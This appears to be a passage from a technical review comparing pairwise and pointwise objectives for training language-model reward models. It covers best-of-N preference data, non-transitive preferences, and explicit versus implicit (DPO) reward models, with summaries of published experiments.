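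A distribution shift can also expose the weakness of pairwise training. If the responses within each training pair never differ in some feature, the model learns little about how that feature affects preferences. In-distribution test pairs usually don't differ in it either, so this gap affects accuracy only when new pairs do. For example, a single language model may write all the responses to a prompt in the same language, tone and format. A pairwise model trained on those responses may then have to rank responses from several language models that differ in all three. A pointwise model may have learned something about these features from differences between prompts, but what it learned may be wrong, as in the second example.

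Taking differences also doesn't help with errors that vary between responses to the same prompt. If people prefer short answers to some questions and long answers to others, a single slope can't fit both, whichever loss determines it. Lee and colleagues prove that without their assumption about the reward, every learning method has a worst case with a regret of at least the order of

√(Cε) + R × √(C × log K / (nm)).

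More data does not eliminate the first part. They leave open whether their assumption holds for language models and whether the same trade-off applies to the Bradley–Terry loss.

In the HelpSteer2 experiment from the previous section, the theory gives a pairwise objective no clear advantage because the ratings contain almost no prompt offset to remove. The results on unfamiliar pairs match this prediction, but the pairwise version did better on held-out pairs from the training source. The adjustable networks or the reused training settings could explain the mismatch.

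### Preferences that no set of scores fits

Unlike differences between ratings, people's preferences may be inconsistent around a loop of comparisons, as when they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the best Bradley–Terry fit depends on which responses are in the training data.

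Even in the best possible case, with unlimited data and a separate adjustable score for every response, the fitted scores don't necessarily predict how often people prefer one particular response to another. They do reproduce each response's average win rate against the responses sampled for training. Because a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate against any fixed mix of responses, the best fit ranks responses by their average win rates.

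Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. A wins both of its comparisons, so it is the natural first choice. The table shows the average win rates for two training sets in which A and B are equally common. A comparison of a response with itself counts as 50%.

| Share of training responses that are C | Average win rate of A | Average win rate of B | Higher score |
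|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.5% | 49.5% | A |
| 33.3% | 56.7% | 60.0% | B |

The order changes when C makes up more than 25% of the training responses. B's easy wins over C then raise its score above A's, even though most people prefer A to B. People's preferences are the same in both datasets, and there is no sampling noise. A developer who adds many weak responses to the training data could therefore reverse the order of two good ones.

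The general theorem is about the size of score differences rather than their order. If the best fit for one mix of responses predicts the wrong preference rate for some pair, another mix of the same responses has a different best fit. The proof uses a mix in which one response from the mispredicted pair appears more often. This gives the error on that pair more weight, so the old scores no longer reproduce the average win rates.

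Pointwise regression with the same freedom to fit every response separately doesn't have this problem. Its best fit gives each response its average rating, whichever other responses are in the data. Without that freedom, a pointwise model also depends on the mix of training data, as the first length example shows. And average ratings may miss preferences that people express only when they compare two responses directly.

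### Choosing which pairs to compare

Developers often build preference data by sampling N responses to a prompt, having a person or a model pick the best one, and pairing it with one of the rejected responses. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) derives what a Bradley–Terry model learns from such pairs and how N affects its accuracy.

They start with a simplified case in which the rejected response is a separate random draw from the same language model. The Bradley–Terry model then fits the data exactly, and the best score for a response is

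log(probability of being the best of N / probability of being a single random draw) + a prompt offset.

These scores rank responses in the same order as the true reward. If no single response is very likely, the score is approximately (N − 1) × log q plus a constant, where q is the share of the language model's responses that are no better than the one being scored. The scores of responses at the 90th and 45th percentiles differ by 0.69 when N is 2 and by 4.85 when N is 8.

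The score gap between two responses depends on how many of the language model's responses fall between them in quality, not on how much better one is. Switching to a different language model can therefore change the gap, although the ideal order of the two responses stays the same.

In practice, the rejected response is usually either the worst of the same N responses or one picked from them at random. The better response then wins every comparison, so the labels don't show how strong a preference is. The loss keeps falling as the score differences grow, so they would grow without bound unless the model or its training limited them. Pukdee and colleagues prove that as N increases, the results approach those for similar cases in which the rejected response is drawn independently.

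The ideal score differences grow roughly in proportion to N, so with a larger N a model can make larger errors without reversing a pair. But a larger N also concentrates the comparisons on a few very good responses, leaving the model with little information about the order of average ones.

Pukdee and colleagues measure this loss of information with a quantity called connectivity, λ. For any two scoring functions the model could learn, they take the mean squared difference between the functions' score gaps on the training pairs and divide it by the same quantity on the test pairs. Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can have. If it is close to zero, two functions can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs. In the equal-length example it is exactly zero, because functions with different slopes give identical score gaps on the training pairs.

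Unlike the bounds for value regression, this measure allows the test pairs to come from a different distribution. For the simplified case, and assuming that the model can represent the ideal scores, pair accuracy on the test pairs is at least

P(|log(q₁/q₂)| ≥ k + M/N) − D × complexity / (N² × k² × λ)

for any positive k, with high probability. P is the share of test pairs that meet the condition, q₁ and q₂ are the two responses' values of q, and M and D are constants. The complexity term falls as the number of training pairs grows. The first part is therefore the share of test pairs that the ideal scores separate clearly, and the second is a penalty for errors in the learned scores. Increasing N reduces the penalty through N² but can increase it through λ, which can shrink exponentially.

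The bound also requires that the language model could have produced every test response. Responses from a very different source may meet this condition but be so unlikely under the model that λ is almost zero, and then the bound guarantees nothing.

The bound suggests using a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. In a simulation, a larger N was better with few pairs, but N = 2 did at least as well with 8,192 or more. With 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8.

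Results on real prompts give more support to the predicted benefit of larger score differences than to the predicted harm from lower connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues sampled Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses to UltraFeedback prompts, labelled them with a gold reward model and trained a linear layer on a fixed network. With N = 16, 2,048 pairs gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, so the larger N needed a quarter of the labels but twice as many generated responses. A small N caught up as the number of pairs grew, but it never did better.

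The theory also predicts that training works best when many of the sampled responses fall between the test responses in quality. Pukdee and colleagues tested this on three tasks by changing how often responses of different quality appeared in the training data. The results were clearest for safety, where adding more low-scoring responses improved accuracy at telling harmful answers from acceptable ones, while adding more high-scoring responses reduced it substantially.

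On mathematics problems, adding high-scoring responses also reduced accuracy, probably because the language model's answers were already about as good as the correct answers in the test pairs. On general instructions, accuracy fell as middling and good responses became more common, and rose as they became less common. The explanations for these two tasks rely more on interpreting the results afterwards, so they are weaker evidence for the theory.

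## What happens when the same model is trained both ways?

Neither objective is consistently better when researchers train the same model both ways. Pairwise training did better on simulated robots and generated video, while classification did better on chat responses with noisy labels. Neither was clearly better on Atari games or in a comparison of human ratings with human preferences. Most of these experiments changed something besides the loss, usually the information in the labels, and few tested both objectives on unfamiliar data.

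### Robots and Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Their reward model scored each moment of behaviour, and the score of a short clip was the sum of those scores. The standard version learned from comparisons of two clips, using a Bradley–Terry loss. An alternative version learned to predict each clip's true total reward, using squared error. In this test, a program supplied both the comparisons and the true rewards, so human error affected neither version.

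Pairwise training worked much better than pointwise training on robot tasks with 700 labels each. On Atari games with 5,500 labels each, the two versions performed differently, but neither was consistently better.

Christiano and colleagues think regression struggled on the robots because the rewards varied so much in size. Suppose most clips have total rewards below 10 and a few have totals near 1,000. Predicting 950 for a clip with a total of 1,000 adds 2,500 to the squared error, while swapping the predictions for two clips with totals of 2 and 8 adds only 72. Training then mainly reduces the errors on the few large totals, even if many ordinary clips stay in the wrong order. On Atari, the researchers avoided this problem by clipping the rewards, so the model effectively predicted only their sign.

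Pairwise training did better on the robots even though its labels were less informative. Two totals show which clip is better and by how much, while a comparison shows only which is better. The clips in a comparison usually began in different situations, so they were more like responses to different prompts than to the same one.

The experiment measured the reward that the trained agents earned, not how accurately the reward model ranked pairs. The agents kept producing new behaviour, so the reward model faced a distribution shift. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. The researchers ran that test only with comparisons, so it doesn't show whether pairwise or pointwise training handles the shift better.

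### Pretraining on rankings or on classes

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) studied which kind of pretraining best prepares a model to learn new preferences from little data. They built large preference datasets from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia edits, pretrained models on them, and then fine-tuned the models on small datasets of summaries, commonsense completions and ethical judgements.

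The pretraining data came in two forms. The ranked form trained a model to score the better text, A, above the worse text, B. The binary form attached a label to each text and trained a model to score "good: A" above "bad: A" and, separately, "bad: B" above "good: B".

Although the binary form consists of pairs, it works as a pointwise objective. The loss for text A is

−log σ(r(good: A) − r(bad: A)),

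and the difference in the brackets depends on A alone. This is the classification loss for A, with that difference as its score.

After fine-tuning on 500 pairs from the new task, models pretrained on the binary form were on average 5 percentage points more accurate than those pretrained on the ranked form. After 5,000 pairs, the advantage was 2 points. Askell and colleagues suggest that ranked pretraining teaches a detailed ordering of texts, which the model must partly unlearn if the new task ranks them differently. An experiment with synthetic data appeared to support this.

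The binary form also produced twice as many comparisons from the same data, which could explain some of the gain. Because every model was trained further on the target task, the experiment measures how quickly a model adapts to new data rather than how accurate it is on that data without further training.

In the same paper, preference models greatly outperformed imitation of good examples on tasks with ranked answers, but usually not on tasks with right and wrong answers. The researchers used the same pairwise loss for both kinds of task, so this is a difference between tasks, not training objectives.

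### Human ratings and human preferences

HelpSteer2 has both ratings and preferences for the same responses, which allows a closer comparison. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each kind of label and tested the results on the original RewardBench. The training data contains no unsafe content, so the benchmark's safety pairs in particular are out-of-distribution.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
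|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley–Terry with a margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Bradley–Terry weighted by strength | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Regression beat the plain Bradley–Terry model by 1.5 points overall. It was about 4 points better on safety and difficult chat, but 2 points worse on reasoning. The plain loss uses only the direction of each preference, although annotators also rated its strength. The weighted version multiplies each pair's loss by that strength, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". Weighting reduced regression's lead to 0.3 points. An accuracy of 93% on the benchmark's 2,985 pairs has a standard error of about 0.5 points,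 so that lead is too small to show which objective is better.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of objective matters less than using all the information in the annotations. How the loss uses that information also matters, because the margin loss used the same preference strengths but brought no overall gain. If a model correctly scores a "much better" response 1 point above the other, the margin loss is 2.13, compared with 0.94 for the weighted loss and 0.31 for the plain one. The margin loss can therefore cause large updates on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

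The two kinds of training differed in other ways. The team dropped pairs with no overall preference or with strong disagreement between annotators, which left 6,766 training pairs out of about 10,000. The regression models trained for two passes over the ratings, while the Bradley–Terry models trained for only one because a second pass made them overfit. Regression used three times as much computing time. The team also chose among saved versions of each model by their RewardBench scores, which makes small differences on that benchmark less reliable. The ID–OOD gap is unknown without an in-distribution accuracy for each model.

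Wang and colleagues also took the regression model, which scored 93.0, and trained it further with the weighted Bradley–Terry loss. Training on the annotators' preferences raised the score to 93.7, while training on preferences derived from the ratings gave 92.9. Switching to a pairwise loss therefore brought no benefit by itself, and the improvement probably came from information in the annotators' preferences that the ratings lacked.

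That improvement is still modest. Some training prompts shared a seven-word sequence with a benchmark prompt, and retraining without them lowered the score from 93.7 to 93.3. Wang and colleagues consider the overlap negligible, but the 0.4-point drop is larger than the 0.3-point gap between regression and weighted Bradley–Terry.

### Preferences treated as separate wins and losses

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton trained reward models with both objectives on the same preferences. Their pointwise model is a classifier that takes each response separately and predicts whether it won or lost its comparison. They use the classifier's score before the sigmoid as the reward.

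They justify this with order consistency, the requirement that the learned reward put responses in the same order as the true reward. The two rewards don't need to have the same scale, because best-of-n depends only on the order. If the classifier gives the winner a positive score and the loser a negative one, the order must be right. A wrong order therefore requires at least one mistake:

P(wrong order) ≤ P(winner classified as loser) + P(loser classified as winner).

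The reverse isn't true. A classifier can label both responses as winners and still give the better one a higher score.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a model that agrees with nearly all the annotations must order most pairs correctly, but the guarantee requires almost perfect labels. With one choice of constants, a model that agrees with 99.75% of annotations must order at least 70% of pairs correctly, provided annotators are right at least 97.3% of the time on 95% of pairs. No model can be expected to agree with annotators more often than they are right, so the annotators would also need an average accuracy of 99.75%, and real preference labels are much noisier than that.

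The experiments therefore matter more than the theorem. Sun and colleagues took responses from Gemma and Llama 3 models to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. They used a gold reward model to compare the responses, and added simulated errors that were more common when two responses had similar rewards. They then trained small neural networks with each objective on the same numerical representations of the text, and also trained a classifier made of decision trees. For each test prompt, each reward model picked the response it scored highest out of 500, and the gold model measured the improvement.

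With 40,000 comparisons, Bradley–Terry training did better than classification when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Classification's performance fell less as errors became more common, and it did better at the higher error rates, up to 38%. It also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, although the main test of dataset size used one of the noisier settings.

The win–loss labels used in classification may explain why Bradley–Terry training was better with clean data. Classification gives a good answer that loses to an excellent one the same label as a terrible answer that loses to a poor one. Bradley–Terry training compares each response with its opponent, so it doesn't have to treat those two losses alike. The experiments don't establish why classification withstands noise better.

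The test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and the same language models wrote both sets of responses. Picking the best of 500 puts extra weight on responses that are rare in random training pairs, but the sources are still the same. This result is therefore weak evidence about which objective is more accurate on another dataset.

### Comparisons across prompts

Sun and colleagues also used the gold model to compare responses to different prompts. These comparisons can set the prompt offset. They may also be easier to label correctly, because responses to different prompts usually differ more in reward than responses to the same prompt.

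The theory suggests how large this effect could be. Suppose rewards for a single prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the chance of a correct label is the sigmoid of the absolute difference between the two rewards. Then about 67.5% of labels will be correct. If average rewards also vary between prompts, with a standard deviation of 1, comparing responses to different prompts raises this to about 72.5%.

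In Sun and colleagues' experiments, training reward models on comparisons across prompts made them better at choosing among responses to the same prompt. The benefit was largest when each prompt's two responses were of similar quality. When they used the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, ordinary same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model. When they used the best and worst instead, comparing across prompts had little effect.

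Pairs of similar responses gave the model little to learn from, as in the equal-length example in the previous section. But comparisons across prompts are unusually easy for the simulated annotator. The gold model scores every response, so it can compare a recipe with a legal explanation as easily as two recipes. People may find the first comparison much harder or use inconsistent standards.

### Video

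*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for generated video. Annotators marked about 250,000 videos as pass or fail on physical plausibility, deformed subjects and match to the prompt. The researchers then trained reward models built on InternVL3, a model that processes images and text.

The pairwise version learned to score passing videos above failing ones, including videos made from different prompts, and to treat pairs of passing videos as ties. The pointwise version learned to classify each video as pass or fail. On held-out videos judged for plausibility and deformity, pairwise training reached 78.5% accuracy and pointwise training 76.0%. Pairwise training without the ties reached 77.6%, so most of the advantage remained when both versions learned only from the distinction between pass and fail.

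Both objectives use the same pass and fail judgements, so the labels are unusually well matched. However, the pairs could combine responses to different prompts, so the pairwise loss also constrained the prompt offset.

Lian and colleagues also collected 50,000 videos from newer generators, including Veo 3 and Seedance 1.0, as an OOD test. They don't report the classifier's accuracy on this test, so the experiment can't show which objective generalises better. The test accuracies for four output layer designs, given in the table, do show how much that design can matter.

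| Output layer | Plausibility and deformity, ID | Plausibility and deformity, OOD | Match to prompt, ID | Match to prompt, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer on the last token | 74.7% | 78.7% | 72.4% | 31.9% |
| Score for the word "yes" | 75.4% | 78.5% | 71.6% | 31.4% |
| Linear layer on a special token | 75.9% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 58.4% |
| SoliReward's design, combining several layers | 78.5% | 80.1% | 79.0% | 60.3% |

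Lian and colleagues attribute the scores near 31% to clustering, in which many videos get exactly the same score. They similarly argue that reward models that output whole numbers or categories such as "good" and "bad" produce ties because their ratings are coarse. One such model had an accuracy of only 1.8% on match to the prompt, which is plausible only if ties count as errors.

Giving ties half credit could change the ranking. The linear layer's OOD accuracy on match to the prompt would then be between 31.9%, if none of the pairs it failed to rank correctly were ties, and 66.0%, if all of them were. SoliReward's design scored 60.3%. Coarse labels can't be the only cause of clustering, because changing only the output layer made it appear in some of these models and not in others.

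In the video experiment, accuracy differed by no more than 1 point between training on pairs from the same prompt and training on pairs from different prompts, in all four combinations of task and test set. This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' result, but their simulated annotators made fewer mistakes when comparing across prompts. In the video experiment, both kinds of pair came from the same pass and fail labels, so neither kind was labelled more accurately.

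The OOD figures are too imprecise to support conclusions from small differences. Lian and colleagues report an OOD accuracy of 80.1% in one comparison and 81.4% in another for what appears to be the same 8-billion-parameter model. The corresponding figures for match to the prompt are 60.3% and 63.5%.

Adding a classification term to the pairwise loss barely changed accuracy, which was 78.3%, but a video generator trained with that reward model scored lower on both quality measures. Lian and colleagues attribute this to a smaller average gap between the scores of passing and failing videos. The size of the gap can't be the whole explanation, because their training algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of videos, so halving every score would leave the result unchanged. The relative spacing of the scores must have changed too.

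Five annotators agreed more often on whether a single video passed or failed than on which of two videos was better, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.49 for pass or fail and 0.35 for comparisons. Christiano and colleagues found the opposite for robot behaviour, where people's comparisons were more consistent than their absolute scores. Judging pass or fail against a written standard may be easier than choosing a number on an open scale.

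Comparing public video reward models is a poor substitute for a matched experiment. VideoScore was trained on ratings and VideoAlign on comparisons. On Lian and colleagues' own generators, VideoScore judged plausibility and deformity more accurately, at 62.3% to VideoAlign's 54.4%. On the newer generators, VideoAlign was more accurate, at 71.6% to 67.1%. The two models had different training data, so the reversal can't be attributed to their objectives.

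### Speech, mathematics and essays

Lee and colleagues cite several other comparisons. Cao and colleagues (2026) found that pairwise training ranked speech by quality more accurately than regression on quality scores. Guan and colleagues (2025) found that pairwise training led to better mathematical reasoning than regression on the estimated values of solution steps, although Lee and colleagues found no advantage for either objective in their own small test.

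In a study of ranking, Pahikkala and colleagues (2013) found that either objective could perform better, depending on the kernel (the function that measures how similar two items are). This fits the theory in the previous section, in which the better objective depends on the features available to the model.

Lee and colleagues also mention that Xie and colleagues (2022) used pairwise objectives to score essays, even though the essays had numerical scores. This example isn't evidence that pairwise training beats regression.

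### The experiments side by side

The table includes Lee and colleagues' experiment with language-model responses and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's regression with and without the mean term, both described earlier.

| Experiment | Same label information? | Result | Test on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | no, more for pointwise | pairwise much better | no separate test |
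| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | no, more for pointwise | no consistent winner | no separate test |
| Askell and colleagues | yes, but twice as many comparisons for pointwise | pointwise better by 2 to 5 points | only after fine-tuning on the new task |
| Wang and colleagues | no, separate ratings and preferences | pointwise ahead by 1.5 points, or 0.3 with weighting | yes, but no ID accuracy |
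| Sun and colleagues | yes | pairwise better with clean labels, pointwise with noisy ones | no |
| Lian and colleagues | nearly, pairwise also used ties | pairwise better by 2.5 points | not for the pointwise model |
| Lee and colleagues | yes | pairwise better with 64 or more responses per prompt | no |
| Modrzejewski and Radzikowski | yes | pairwise better by 2.5 points ID, pointwise by 3.1 points OOD | yes |

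Only two of these experiments test both objectives on data from another source without further training, and only Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's gives ID and OOD accuracy for both. Their result favours pointwise training on the OOD data, but it comes from one pair of datasets, and the earlier reservation about tuning applies.

When pairwise and pointwise versions of a model were trained on the same numerical ratings of language-model responses, the pairwise version was somewhat better at ranking responses to the same prompt on familiar data. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, however, this advantage was clear only with many responses per prompt. Only one experiment tested whether the advantage carries over to a new dataset, and there the pointwise version ranked responses better.

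With binary labels, no objective has a consistent advantage. Classification did better with Sun and colleagues' noisy preferences but worse with Lian and colleagues' pass–fail judgements. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiment, regression on win–loss labels also did worse than Bradley–Terry training on unfamiliar pairs.

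## Why do models trained with the same pairwise loss still generalise differently?

Two reward models trained on the same pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss can still rank unfamiliar responses differently, because they may compute their scores differently or have started from different language models. In some experiments, how a model computed its score affected accuracy on unfamiliar data more than whether its loss was pairwise or pointwise.

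### Explicit and implicit reward models

An explicit reward model is the usual kind, with an added linear layer. If w is the layer's weights and h the network's final vector, then, leaving out the constant,

explicit score = w · h(x, y).

An implicit reward model instead compares the language model's probability for a response before and after training:

implicit score = β × ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

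Here π(y | x) is the trained model's probability for response y, π₀(y | x) is the starting model's probability for it, and β is a positive constant. Every response starts with a score of zero. If training doubles a response's probability, its score becomes 0.69β, and if training halves it, the score becomes −0.69β.

Most implicit reward models come from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry loss with implicit scores in place of explicit ones. Researchers can therefore train implicit and explicit reward models with the same starting network, pairs and loss, and change only the formula for the score.

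The implicit formula also fixes the prompt offset, which an explicit Bradley–Terry model leaves undetermined. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt must add up to 1, so training can't raise all their scores at once. But this constraint doesn't depend on how good the responses are, so it doesn't make scores comparable across prompts.

### A difference that appears only on new data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison of implicit and explicit reward models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. Across 35 experiments and five train–test shifts, the implicit model was on average 3 percentage points less accurate than the explicit one on the shifted data, and at worst 7 points less.

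In the main experiments, they trained both kinds of model on UltraFeedback, on votes from Chatbot Arena, or on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They tested each model on held-out pairs from its own training source and on five other datasets. The table shows pair accuracy averaged over the three training sets.

| Starting model | Explicit, ID | Implicit, ID | Explicit, OOD | Implicit, OOD |
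|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 74.5% | 73.4% | 64.0% | 60.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 77.8% | 78.8% | 67.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.6% | 77.8% | 67.3% | 64.1% |

On average, explicit and implicit reward models were equally accurate on in-distribution (ID) data, but explicit models were 2.8 points more accurate on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Average accuracy therefore fell by 10.4 points from ID to OOD data for explicit models and by 13.2 points for implicit ones. A developer who tested only on data from the training source would not have seen this difference.

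Lin and colleagues also report that the explicit model beat the implicit one in 52.4% of ID comparisons and 95.2% of OOD comparisons. These percentages probably come from comparing averages over several test sets, because results on individual datasets were less one-sided. With Gemma-2B, the implicit model did better in 4 of the 15 combinations of training set and OOD test set, though never by much more than a point.

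Two further tests, both with Gemma-2B, examined new responses and new prompts separately. In one, Llama 3 models wrote new responses to UltraFeedback prompts and GPT-4 labelled them. In the other, models trained on summaries of Reddit posts ranked summaries of news articles. The implicit model was less accurate in both.

Training settings could account for some of the difference on unfamiliar data. Lin and colleagues chose the settings separately for each kind of model, by accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. That gave each kind a fair chance on familiar data, but it meant the explicit models trained for one pass over the data, while the implicit models trained for two passes at a fifth of the learning rate.

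### How one training step changes other scores

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain the difference by working out how a single training step changes the reward for a response outside the training pair. To simplify the mathematics, they assume that training adjusts only the last layer, which is w in the explicit model and the matrix that converts a vector into next-token probabilities in the implicit model.

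For the explicit model, the step changes the new response's score by

η × g × h(new) · [h(preferred) − h(rejected)],

where η is the learning rate and g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong preference. The score rises if the new response's vector aligns better with the preferred response's vector than with the rejected one's. The words themselves matter only through these vectors. Language models tend to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, so a paraphrase of the preferred response should gain too.

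For the implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, with one token from the new response and one from a training response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two tokens' contexts by a coefficient:

ρ = [1 if the tokens are identical, otherwise 0] − p(new token in the training token's place) − p(training token in the new token's place) + overlap.

The overlap measures how closely the model's predictions for the two places agree. Terms from the preferred response count positively, and those from the rejected response count negatively.

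If the two tokens are identical, ρ is positive and the effect resembles that in the explicit model. If they differ but either would fit well in the other's place, as with synonyms, ρ is usually negative. Training can therefore lower the score of a response that means the same as the preferred one, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, and making "yes" more likely leaves less for "sure".

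Suppose a model can give only four answers to a question, and it takes one training step on a pair in which people preferred "yes" to "no". For the explicit model, suppose each answer's vector is a single number, positive for agreement and negative for disagreement. The two columns of changes are in different units, so changes can be compared only within a column.

| Answer | Starting probability | Change in implicit score | Vector | Change in explicit score |
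|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes (preferred) | 0.4 | +0.8 | 1.0 | +2.0 |
| sure | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.8 | +1.6 |
| no (rejected) | 0.2 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| never | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.6 |

Both models learn to score "yes" above "no", but only the explicit model also learns to score "sure" above "never". In the implicit model, the scores of "sure" and "never" fall by the same amount, so they stay tied.

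Razin and colleagues turn this into a theorem. It assumes that the network's vectors stay fixed, that every response is a single token, that each kind of model is able to rank all the training pairs correctly, and that the learning rate is small enough. The test pairs contain only tokens that never appeared as responses in training. Under these conditions:

- Both models eventually rank every training pair correctly.
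- The implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50%, however long it trains.
- The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every test pair that the maximum-margin separator ranks correctly. This separator is the shortest weight vector that puts each preferred training response at least 1 point above the rejected one.

The second point holds because each token has its own row in the implicit model's output matrix, and training on single-token responses changes only the rows of tokens that appear in those responses. The rows for two unseen tokens keep their starting values. Training can still change the two tokens' probabilities, but only by the same factor, so their scores are always equal and every test pair is a tie.

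The explicit model's guarantee depends on how well the vectors for unseen responses align with those for the training responses. If they align poorly, the separator may rank the test pairs badly, and the theorem guarantees little. Its assumptions also differ greatly from ordinary practice, where responses are hundreds of tokens long, most of the tokens are familiar, and training adjusts the whole network.

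### Paraphrases

Razin and colleagues dropped those assumptions in their experiments and trained all the weights. In the simplest test, prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred responses agreed and the rejected ones disagreed, each in one of four fixed wordings. They trained four small language models as both explicit and implicit reward models, with three seeds each, and tested them on the original wordings and on new ones with the same meaning.

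| Test responses | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, training and new prompts | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| New wording, training prompts | 1.0 | 0.022 |
| New wording, new prompts | 1.0 | 0.019 |

An accuracy of 0.02 is far below the 0.5 of random guessing, so the implicit models had learned something that systematically reversed the new pairs. They may have learned to give lower scores to responses that begin with "My". Two of the four rejected training responses begin with "My judgement", while none of the preferred ones begins with "My". Training that makes this opening less likely would also lower the scores of the two new agreeing responses, which both begin with "My response would be". This fits the theory, but the near-zero accuracy may depend on these particular wordings, and others could have given a result closer to 0.5.

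### Chat and mathematics

A larger experiment used three seeds and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained one set of reward models on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, which contains correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. They distinguished token-level shifts, which change the wording but largely keep the kind of content, from domain shifts, which change the subject.

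| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | in-distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | token-level shift | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | domain shift | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | in-distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | token-level shift | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | domain shift | 50.5% | 51.7% |

For the models trained on UltraFeedback, the token-level shifts were paraphrases and French and Spanish translations of the test responses. The explicit models had their largest lead on the paraphrases, at 68.7% to 57.9%, and the explicit model scored higher in every matched pair of runs. Faulty paraphrases can't explain this, because the researchers read 40 of them and found one that changed the meaning, and a language model flagged 9 of the full 400.

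Judging by the ID–OOD gap alone would have wrongly favoured the implicit models here. Under token-level shifts, their accuracy fell by only 4.4 points, compared with 8.7 for the explicit models, but they started so much lower that they were still 6.3 points behind.

Lin and colleagues found no average difference on familiar data, but in Razin and colleagues' experiments the explicit models trained on UltraFeedback were more than 10 points ahead. Razin and colleagues reason that held-out pairs from the same dataset are themselves a mild token-level shift, since they resemble the training pairs in content but use different words. Training set size may explain why the results differ. Lin and colleagues used about 100,000 UltraFeedback examples, which leave far fewer unfamiliar wordings than the 2,000 that Razin and colleagues used. Neither paper tested this explanation directly.

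The evidence that implicit models do better under domain shift is weaker than the evidence that they do worse under token-level shift. After training on UltraFeedback, they scored higher on RewardBench's mathematics pairs (73.7% to 51.3%) and code pairs (83.0% to 75.4%), but were level on RewardMATH. The RewardBench mathematics result is hard to interpret because the reWordBench study showed that layout alone can separate the correct responses in that set from the incorrect ones. After training on RewardMATH, the implicit models scored well above the others on code (74.0% to 60.4%) but slightly below them on all four versions of UltraFeedback, where both kinds of model scored below 50%.

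Lin and colleagues' results on RewardBench partly point the other way. When trained on UltraFeedback, their explicit Gemma-2B model scored 83.0% on the reasoning category (mathematics and code), while the implicit one scored 71.7%. The implicit model did better on reasoning only when trained on Chatbot Arena votes, scoring 73.6% to the explicit model's 62.0%. So an implicit model can do better on a new subject, but it is unclear which subjects and training sets produce this result.

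### Do implicit models have to learn to generate?

An older explanation for the weakness of implicit models is that they have a harder task. Raising a response's implicit score means raising its probability, so an implicit model that learns to recognise correct answers seems to have to learn to produce them too, which for many problems is much harder than checking them.

Razin and colleagues prove that this argument fails. Suppose we multiply the starting model's probability of every correct response by e^(δ/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The new model scores every correct response exactly δ above every incorrect one, so its pair accuracy is perfect. But its total probability of giving a correct response is at most e^(δ/β) times the starting model's. If δ equals β, that limit is about 2.7, so a model that started with one correct answer per billion attempts would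 still give fewer than three.

The proof shows that such a model exists but doesn't show that training would find it, so the paper also includes an experiment. Each prompt described a network of ten points, with lines joining some pairs. A correct response listed the points in the order of a Hamiltonian cycle, a route along the lines that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network.

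The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 1,000 pairs of correct and incorrect routes. On 200 new networks, the implicit version had an accuracy of 0.993 and the explicit version 0.980. The difference is two or three networks, too few to show that the implicit version is the better checker. When the researchers asked the implicit version to generate one route for each training and test network, none of the routes were correct. It therefore didn't need to generate correct routes in order to recognise them.

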